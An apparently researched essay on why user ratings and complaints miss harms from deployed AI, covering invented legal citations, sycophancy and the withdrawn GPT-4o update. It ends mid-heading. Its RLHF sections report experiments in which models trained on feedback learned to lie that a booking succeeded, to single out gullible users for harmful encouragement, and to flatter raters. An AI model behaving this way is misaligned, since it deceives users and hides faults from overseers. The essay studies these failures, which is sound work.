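# Harms That User Feedback on Deployed AI Systems Tends to Miss

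## How a failure in use reaches the developer

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what developers learn from each release to correct the next. Much of what they learn comes from users, who rate answers, complain, choose one version over another, or stop using the system. This works well for faults that annoy the user. Complaints rarely follow errors that nobody notices, failures that users like, harm to people who were not using the system, effects that build up over months, or rare actions with large consequences. Whether the developer learns of a failure depends on a series of small steps, several of which take place in the user's mind.

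### Why developers release in steps

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted the practice of releasing models in steps partly because it had guessed wrong about misuse. In June 2020 it began giving outside programmers access to its language model GPT-3, with safeguards against the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who wanted the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of outputs because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long misleading texts, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks that staff saw in practice. The main argument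 for releasing models in steps is that such problems are hard to foresee in a laboratory.

By March 2025, OpenAI had a more general argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most tasks) arrives in a sudden jump, and until then a developer can only practice for it and treat current models with outsized caution. OpenAI held this view when it initially withheld GPT-2. It now holds the second view, that general intelligence is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and its older *Our approach to AI safety* makes the related point that people discuss AI better once they have used it.

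OpenAI does not claim that use reveals every problem. It tests models before release and monitors them afterwards, and it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In 2022 it asked which safety incidents it might still be failing to detect. It also noted that a user's interests can differ from society's. For example, fully automated copywriting may benefit the person who sells the copy but degrade the information everyone else reads.

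### What users send back

User-facing feedback is whatever reaches a developer from its users. The forms vary a good deal. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for it, from chatbots to shopping assistants. The main forms measure rather different things:

- A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows that one person liked or disliked one answer enough to click. It carries no reason.
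- A written complaint can carry a reason, provided the user knows what went wrong. Many don't say. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite real examples as bare as "wrong".
- A comparison choice shows which of two answers a user prefers. If both contain the same false claim, the choice tells the developer nothing about it.
- An A/B test gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of people on the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a withdrawn GPT-4o update, lists what the company reads off such tests: thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. So the test is only as good as those signals.
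- Usage figures show what people do: whether they accept a suggestion, how long they stay, whether they return.
- Remarks inside the conversation ("no, I meant the other file") show that an answer missed, and sometimes how.

Usage figures are hard to interpret, even though they seem the most objective of these signals. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones, so a long session may indicate trouble rather than engagement. Acceptance rates work for code completion, but in a chat the user often has nothing to accept. Retention shows only belatedly that someone was unhappy, and it doesn't show why.

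The fact that a user left a conversation doesn't show whether they were satisfied or fed up. Users often leave once they have what they want, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). But in *UXBench*, a study of logs from a large Chinese assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that more than 83% of conversations in a sample of complaints stopped right after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

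All these signals depend on what the user perceives. Nam and colleagues say this is true of their own method, because a programmer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

Other channels do not require a user to report a problem. Developers can search their logs, auditors can examine a system, researchers can run experiments, and court cases and press reports can reveal harm that no rating mentions. Log analysis that counts how often people rephrase a question still depends on their noticing a bad answer, but analysis of the exchange itself does not. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used the second kind on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

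Users catch problems that model judges miss, so automated reading does not make users redundant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared how well models improved flawed answers with and without the remarks that real users had made about them. The remarks raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, another model asked to choose the better answer picked that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The measurements on real conversations are not very reliable, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. But feedback also raised the share of problems fixed in a more controlled experiment with planted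 errors and simulated feedback, where the check agreed well with people.

### The feedback chain

Before a failure can lead to a correction, someone has to see the result and judge it to be a fault. That person then has to trace the fault to the AI system, rather than to a colleague, a website or their own mistake, and report it. Finally, the developer has to give the report enough weight to act on it.

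The first four steps fix how many reports a developer can expect. Let F be the number of failures, n the share that somebody notices, t the share of those that the person traces to the system, and r the share of those that the person reports. Then:

Expected reports = F × n × t × r

Each share applies only to the failures that survived the previous step, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent.

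Suppose a system produces 10,000 failures of one kind, and users notice 30% of them, trace 80% of those to the system, and report 2% of the failures they trace. The developer can expect 48 reports. If a second kind of failure is just as common and just as harmful, but users notice only 1% of cases, the developer can expect 1.6 reports at the same tracing and reporting rates. If reports arrive independently, the developer has about a one in five chance of receiving none.

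A team that ranks its problems by the number of complaints would put the first fault thirty times higher than the second, and it couldn't learn from the reports that the two are equally common. The last step can widen the gap further, because the team can easily attribute a single report to a confused user.

### Who rates, and how often

The 2% guess for reporting can be compared with published counts of ratings, which are low almost everywhere, though they measure different things. In the Google study, 372 programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%; counted by conversation, the share was 2%. Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%, among users who had opted in to sharing their logs. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that people voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, on a public tool that reviews research papers. *Understanding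 Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives a feedback rate below 2% of reports for a scientific research assistant. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) repeats an earlier paper's claim that 1–3% of *users* give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. That figure is not comparable with the others, because it may count a person who clicks once a year.

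These figures give the share of all outputs, good ones included, that draw a rating, whereas r concerns only failures that a user has already noticed and traced. The Google data allow a rough upper bound. About 7% of turns, or some 2,500, carried negative sentiment. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-downs on those turns, users would have rated only about 8% of the answers that visibly annoyed them. The Chinese logs are harder to interpret. They contain 65 dislikes, 386 complaints or dismissals in words, and more than 15,000 repeated or rephrased questions, some of which surely had nothing to do with a bad answer. So 2% is a reasonable round number for an example, but it is not a measurement.

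Some users give no feedback because clicking a thumb does nothing for the task at hand. Others don't find the buttons. Frik and colleagues list poor discoverability among the common faults of current feedback tools. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, about 16% of whom did not report using the interface's feedback features. Among the 78 of these who answered a question about why, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they did not know the option existed. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of conversational systems and identified four barriers to good feedback, one of which is verifiability. A person who cannot check an answer has nothing to report, which lowers n as well as r.

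The users who give feedback are not a random sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and most respondents to the May 2023 survey were young early adopters, so the results are weak evidence about today's much larger public. The survey's finding about motives may matter more. Among the 152 people who had written comments, social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed reasons, and most wanted to improve the product or report a bug. Only 11% said they had received any follow-up, which gives users little incentive to write again.

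Feedback also leans different ways in different channels. The paper-reviewing tool received 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, but remarks inside conversations are more often negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes negative feedback as frequent in later turns and positive feedback as rare, and the Google programmers' messages were negative about seven times as often as they were positive. These are different products, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the channel caused the difference. Still, a developer that read only votes could form quite a different idea of how its system was doing than if it read only remarks.

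### When more feedback does not help

Low response rates leave developers short of data, and up to a point they can fix this by collecting more of the same feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built an interface that helps people formulate feedback, and in a trial, its 20 participants gave more and better feedback. Suppose a developer did the same and raised r tenfold, from 2% to 20%. In the invented example, the visible fault would produce 480 reports and the hidden one 16. Sixteen reports may well be enough to start an investigation.

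A structural miss is a failure that stays unseen because of how the channel works, so more feedback of the same kind does little to reveal it. One of the shares may be close to zero for the whole class of failure, so the product stays close to zero even if r increases. Or users may approve of what harms them, in which case a tenfold increase in ratings makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

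The boundary between the two is not sharp, and the hidden fault in the example is close to it. Its 16 reports come from the users best able to notice errors, and they probably concern the errors that were easiest to notice. A developer could fix every error in those reports and still know little about the 9,900 failures that nobody caught. A structural miss is also specific to a particular channel, so a failure that no rating will ever show may be obvious to an auditor or to someone who searches the logs.

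The five classes of harm break the chain at different points:

| Class | Definition | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-salience error | An error that its recipient cannot tell from a correct result without more checking than they are likely to do | Noticing: the answer looks fine |
| Failure that users like | A harmful response that the user welcomes | Judging: the user sees the response and approves of it |
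| Non-user harm | Harm to someone who was not using the system when it caused the harm | Having a channel: the injured person has no button to press |
| Cumulative effect | A change that comes from repeated use, where no single exchange counts as a failure | Tracing the cause over time: there is no one answer to complain about |
| Rare high-stakes action | An action so infrequent that past use reveals little about its rate, and so costly that one occurrence matters | Occurring: F may be zero until the damage happens |

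The third row follows from the design of the interface. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, a person has to prompt ChatGPT before its feedback features become available, so someone harmed by another person's use cannot rate the answer that caused the harm. In the last row, unlike the others, the people involved may do everything right. They might notice a disastrous action at once, trace it correctly and report it within the hour, but the developer would still have had no earlier cases to learn from.

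A real failure can fit more than one row. A user who accepts a wrong dosage from a chatbot and passes it on to a relative has missed an error and put a non-user at risk. If the relative falls ill, they may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

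## Errors the user does not notice

Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of 50 milligrams when the right dose is 5. The sentence is grammatical, the unit is right, and people often see the number 50 on medicine boxes. This is a low-salience error because most readers would move on without doing the check that would expose it.

A low-salience error is one that users tend not to notice, even if it is serious or frequent. An unnoticed tenfold error in a dose can kill. A system could get every tenth date wrong for a year without anyone remarking on it, while a single answer in garbled characters might draw a complaint the same day. Errors that people notice but don't report are a different problem. If a programmer sees that a suggested function is wrong and rewrites it, a better feedback button might capture what they know, but it would not capture errors that users haven't noticed.

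Whether an error gets noticed depends on who is reading. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations. The lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Both sides saw the same invented cases. But the lawyers had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, while opposing counsel had a client who stood to gain if the cases did not exist.

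An error can also become more or less noticeable over time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe several errors for their feedback experiment, including a database command that is meant to delete inactive accounts but omits the condition "inactive" and so deletes every account. A hurried reader may well miss the omission, but the mistake will be obvious once the command has run. Other coding errors can go unnoticed even when the code runs. If a reversed condition lets the wrong people into a system, those people have little reason to complain. If a transcript drops the word "not" from a doctor's dictation, it might look odd to the doctor that afternoon but normal to a colleague a month later.

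### Why fluent systems produce such errors

People mostly ask AI systems about things they do not know. Someone who asks what a court decided in 1993 has no answer in mind to compare with the system's. Experts often use these systems to avoid reading something, and then they are about as unlikely to notice an error as anyone else.

Checking an AI system's work can take as much effort as doing the work. If a system condenses a sixty-page report into one page, the only sure way to find out whether it left out a crucial qualification is to read the sixty pages. Transcripts and research are also slow to check, whereas a user can quickly run a test on a program or plug a solution back into an equation.

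A careless human author often leaves other signs, such as misspelled names or a vague reference, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Charlotin made this point about the law to the news agency AFP, in a report that The Straits Times published as *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a cited case exists is to look it up.

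Errors are easier to notice when there is another version to compare with, but a user sees only one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant small errors in good answers, then gave another model both versions. The second model preferred the original in about 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of error.

A crude rule ties these points together. A reader will check an answer when

p × L > c

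where p is the reader's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss they would avoid by finding out, and c is the cost of checking. Nobody does this sum, but it helps to separate the causes. Long source documents raise c. Fluent prose lowers p, and it does so without making the answer any more likely to be right. Some kinds of training may push p lower still, by rewarding answers that persuade.

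### What journalists found in answers about news

Users cannot report errors they do not notice, but researchers can count these errors by having experts check the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 public media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

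Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI-generated answers they reviewed, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. The security association ASIS notes that 81% had some problem when minor faults are included.

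Professionals found these errors by looking for them. Because the study did not start from user complaints, it measures how often answers fail but not how many of the failures an ordinary reader would have noticed. Readers would notice some without a journalist's help, such as refusals to answer legitimate questions and inappropriate language, both of which the BBC/EBU toolkit accompanying the study lists as faults.

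Users are more likely to miss sourcing errors. To discover that a broadcaster never reported a claim attributed to it, a reader has to check the broadcaster's own reporting. Users can also miss outdated information, because someone who asks who holds an office after losing track will be satisfied with last year's answer.

Users of a large Chinese assistant clicked "dislike" in 0.16% of sessions. The difference between that figure and the 20% does not measure unnoticed errors, because the products and tasks differ and most people who notice a fault never click anything. Together, the two figures show only that ratings are a poor guide to how often answers are wrong.

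ASIS reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the later study. The 37% is lower than the later study's overall 45%, so it probably covers only the part of that study that resembles the old one. Developers can evidently reduce errors of this kind, but the BBC had published its findings and the models had changed between the two studies, so the drop is weak evidence that user complaints caused it. The journalists did their evaluation in June and July 2025, and later assistants may do better or worse.

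### Who finds the invented cases

Court filings come closer to a field test, because someone used a system for real work and missed an error that a different person later found. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where the use of AI remained an allegation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in December 2025. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put it at 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and above 2,000 by November, and reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

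Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified errors that AI had caused or seemed to have caused. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. The users had not flagged any errors to the court before filing, and many had not understood that AI tools can produce false results.

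Opposing lawyers sometimes catch the error quickly. In a New York mortgage case that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes, the lender's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's papers eventually contained 23 fake citations, because his counsel kept adding more while defending the first ones.

But opponents miss these errors more often than one might expect of trained people with a motive to look. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one side's opening brief were fabrications. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, reports that the opposing lawyers apparently learned of this only when the court demanded an explanation, and that the court declined to award them their fees. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* tells of another appeal in which the judges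 themselves noticed at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious, and one of them asked opposing counsel why they had not raised it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, both sides filed invented citations and the court found them all by itself. (Clio sells software to law firms.)

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, has a plausible explanation. Many citations support uncontroversial side points, so there is little reason to track them down. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer still has to review whatever it flags, rule out typing errors and write up the result, and the client pays for this work. In the rule above, c is substantial and L is close to zero for any one citation.

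The database is good evidence that users miss many serious errors. It cannot show what share they miss, because courts never hear of the invented cases that lawyers spot and delete before filing. The total is also too low, perhaps by a lot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many fakes probably go unspotted, that judges don't mention many of those they do spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The growth in the count is hard to interpret because more people are using AI for legal work and more judges are looking out for invented cases.

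The database probably also leans towards errors that are easy to prove, such as citations of cases that don't exist. Showing that a real case does not support the claim attached to it takes longer, and an argument that merely weakens the client's position may never be pointed out.

Invented citations have been notorious since *Mata*, so developers have hardly needed users to report the problem. To test whether it persists, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT at some point, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of them. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Later models may well do better. Still, these figures count only citations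 that match no real case or carry the wrong name. The newer models also cited more cases per document and more obscure ones, which are harder to check. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33%.

Court decisions also give developers a way to learn about errors that their users missed, but only 34 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample identified the AI tool. A developer reading the other 80 could not tell whether its own product was to blame.

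### What users do catch

People do notice many false answers. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 publicly reported incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations with documented text. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of incidents. However, a collection of public reports could hardly include false answers that nobody noticed.

The best evidence on the other side is the two-part experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which feedback helped models repair flawed answers.

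The synthetic part used 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's model o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a logical condition. It also wrote the feedback that a user might have given. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer, with and without that feedback.

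The natural part used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected, asked for clarification or repeated the request. The share of problems fixed was as follows:

| Data | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model on synthetic data. The gain is similar.)

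In a smaller test with planted errors, even feedback that said only "wrong" raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. This matters for errors that are hard to notice, because a user who can't say what is wrong may still vaguely suspect a mistake. If people typed "are you sure?" more often, they might expose some errors they couldn't identify themselves.

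Every case in the natural data began with a user who had already reacted to the answer, so the sample could not include conversations in which the user accepted a false claim and left. The synthetic data had no users, and the model that wrote the feedback had just inserted the error itself, so it did not have to find it. The experiment therefore measures how useful a report is once somebody has noticed a problem, but not how often people notice one.

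The experiment came close to measuring that. Gemini 3 Flash also rated each planted error as easy, medium or hard for a general reader to spot, but the paper gives no results by difficulty. It leaves open whether feedback helped most with the hard errors and, more importantly, whether real people would have objected to the faulty answers if shown them without warning.

Before using the natural feedback, the researchers had a model filter out remarks that reflected only one person's taste or circumstances, such as a wish that the pasta recipe had been vegan. Just under half of the remarks remained. Much of what users notice seems to be that an answer isn't what they wanted, which is different from noticing that it is false. The researchers also considered having people compare the improved answers by hand, but gave up because the answers were long, small details were hard to track, and the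 subjects required broad expertise. Most users, unlike the researchers' annotators, don't know to look for faults.

The table also shows that the large model repaired 86.3% of the planted errors with no feedback, so an automatic second check may fix errors that a reader would miss. That figure is probably inflated, because the large model was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also made the errors. A second check by a model may also miss the same things as the first.

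### When a check would have been cheap

A critic could fairly say that invented citations are not hidden, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and Hicks describes free tools that help anyone do it. The lawyer skipped a basic part of the job, and it seems odd to blame the feedback channel for that.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. In May 2026, The Straits Times reports, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over invented and misrepresented quotations, and wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". This seems right as a ruling on who must answer for a filing, but it does not help the developer, who receives no report whether the user was careless or unable to catch the error. Whether an error counts as low-salience depends on what people are likely to do, so if they predictably skip an easy check, the error stays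 as hidden as one that is hard to check.

Why a user skips the check matters because it affects what might help. The lawyer in *Noland* said he had not verified the quotations because he did not know that AI often fabricates legal sources, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). His estimate of p was close to zero. A clear warning might have changed that, although Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of new cases have followed the American Bar Association's formal warning of July 2024.

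At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors are independent. Yet a lawyer who spot-checks three of the 20 will find no errors about 82% of the time, and will then probably check fewer next time. To be safe, the lawyer has to check all 20, and even quick checks on that many use up a good part of the time the system saved.

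The check may be difficult for people without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues point out that these people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. They account for most of the decisions in the database, so the typical user here is not a careless professional.

The Louisiana case is harder to explain away because a law clerk had already found fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven bad quotations in it. To the developer, this may have looked like a success, because the user pointed out a fault, received a revision, and left, apparently satisfied.

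The lawyer was at fault for the brief, but the developer heard nothing about the errors because the feedback channel depended on a check that the user had little reason to perform for the developer's benefit. Making it easier to leave a rating would not have changed anything, but a product that looked up each citation before showing it might have. Liu and colleagues tested software of this kind on excerpts with planted errors. Their best system, built on GPT-5, reliably caught nonexistent cases and found 82.8% of the errors overall. But it took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, and its scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms. It found only 18.2% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers for court opinions are hard to get without a subscription.

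## Failures that users rate highly

A user who enjoys a harmful answer may click thumbs-up, which gives the developer a reason to produce more answers like it, whereas an error the user misses produces no feedback. Most of the documented cases involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a sister, the assistant replies that the user did nothing wrong, and the user leaves pleased and doesn't call her.

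### Why high ratings favour overrated answers

A rating shows how good an answer looked to one person. It has two parts:

R = Q + E

A rating depends on both the answer's real quality and the rater's error in judging it. A developer who keeps the highest-rated answers gets some that are good and some that raters overrated, and the ratings don't show which is which.

The mix depends on how widely Q and E vary. If both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, then for an answer rated r points above average,

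expected error = r × s_E² / (s_Q² + s_E²)

where s_Q and s_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. If these are equal, half of the apparent advantage is error. Say each is one point. The best-rated of ten answers will look about 2.2 points better than average and really be 1.1 points better. The best-rated of a hundred will look about 3.5 points better, and again only half of that is real. So choosing by rating does improve quality in this simple case, and a developer would be foolish to ignore ratings. But the harder it selects, the more it overestimates what it has got.

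Ratings become more misleading when the same feature of an answer lowers its quality and raises its rating. Telling someone that their business plan will fail may be the most useful reply, yet they may mark it down. Suppose a frank answer has a quality of 6 and the user takes off 1 for the bad news, while a flattering answer has a quality of 4 and the user adds 2 because it is pleasant to read. The flattering answer then gets a rating of 6 and the frank one gets 5.

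Collecting more ratings averages out the mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but not the error caused by a liking for praise that many raters share. Suppose 80% of ratings for the old version of an assistant are thumbs-up, against 82% for the new one, and flattery accounts for the whole difference. With 100 ratings for each version, the developer couldn't tell the difference from chance. With 100,000, it could be practically certain that users prefer the new version, but it would be wrong to conclude that the new version is better.

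Training on ratings has much the same effect as selecting by them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of answers, train a second model (called a reward model or preference model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns the raters' errors along with their sound judgments.

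### Early experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human feedback widens the gap between what is correct and what looks correct. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

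After training, the readers approved answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, and the students approved programs 14 points more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the readers accepted rose from 41% or 47%, depending on which of two reward models the researchers used, to 65% or 70%. They reported that the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for its wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones still passed every test the students thought to try.

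These results now look weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on the experiment and found that its code had cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), when the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were given none of the story. In terms of the formula, quality could hardly vary, so training could raise little except the error.

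They repeated the story task with the full text, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while losing accuracy. They attribute the whole original effect to the missing text, but their own check doesn't quite support that. When they cut text from the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the instruction to reason must have mattered too.

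Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. That is true of a reader with three minutes, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should not see the story. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training with paid raters teaches models to mislead. The critics do accept that optimising for feedback from users creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products.

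One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had co-led an experiment on this point, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). Carroll and his colleagues repeatedly retrained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to the assistant as if to a therapist, and the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would rate that highly.

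The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else decent advice. A developer who looked at average ratings would see a slight improvement. The model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests didn't reveal the problem either.

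Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even though it improved scores on safety tests. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is a small example of a much broader claim by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, that training on feedback hides problems.

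No real person took part in the experiment. The simulated vulnerable users were gullible by design, though the effect also appeared when the model was not told this directly. The researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. Larger open models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it, but it doesn't show how often real users give such ratings.

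### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's explanation, published on 2 May, is unusually detailed about what the company knew before the release.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger. Memory also made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence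 that it does so broadly.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one likely cause among several. They weren't entirely new to training either, since OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used them to shape its models. The lesson is more about how much weight to give ratings than about whether to use them.

The automated test results mostly looked good before release. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. The small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, whose job includes talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy.

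OpenAI then trusted a favourable A/B test over the vague unease of testers it had hired for their judgment, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting its automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

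Users, in aggregate, rated a bad update favorably and preferred it to the old version, and the company went ahead with it because of those results.

Second, wider use exposed the problem quickly. The detection lag, the time between a failure and the developer learning of it, was about three days from the start of the release, or longer counting from the A/B test, whose users already had the new model. A supporter of iterative deployment can reasonably cite this as an example of the method working. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI followed that weekend, so users were not simply fooled.

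The same model pleased users in the test and failed with the public. OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback without allowing for how people's use of the assistant changes over time. Users may enjoy one flattering answer but be tired of the flattery by the tenth. Scale probably mattered too, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and a response that most of them find merely nice can alarm a few, who then describe it in words. The update was also a large and sudden change, so people could compare the assistant with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery through ten small updates, users would have had less of a contrast to notice after each one, and they might not have complained.

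Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and planned a trial phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, though volunteers who like a flattering model would report that they like it. The promise about blocking launches is probably the most useful of these measures, because the company already had the other evidence in April but no rule requiring it to act on it.

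### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

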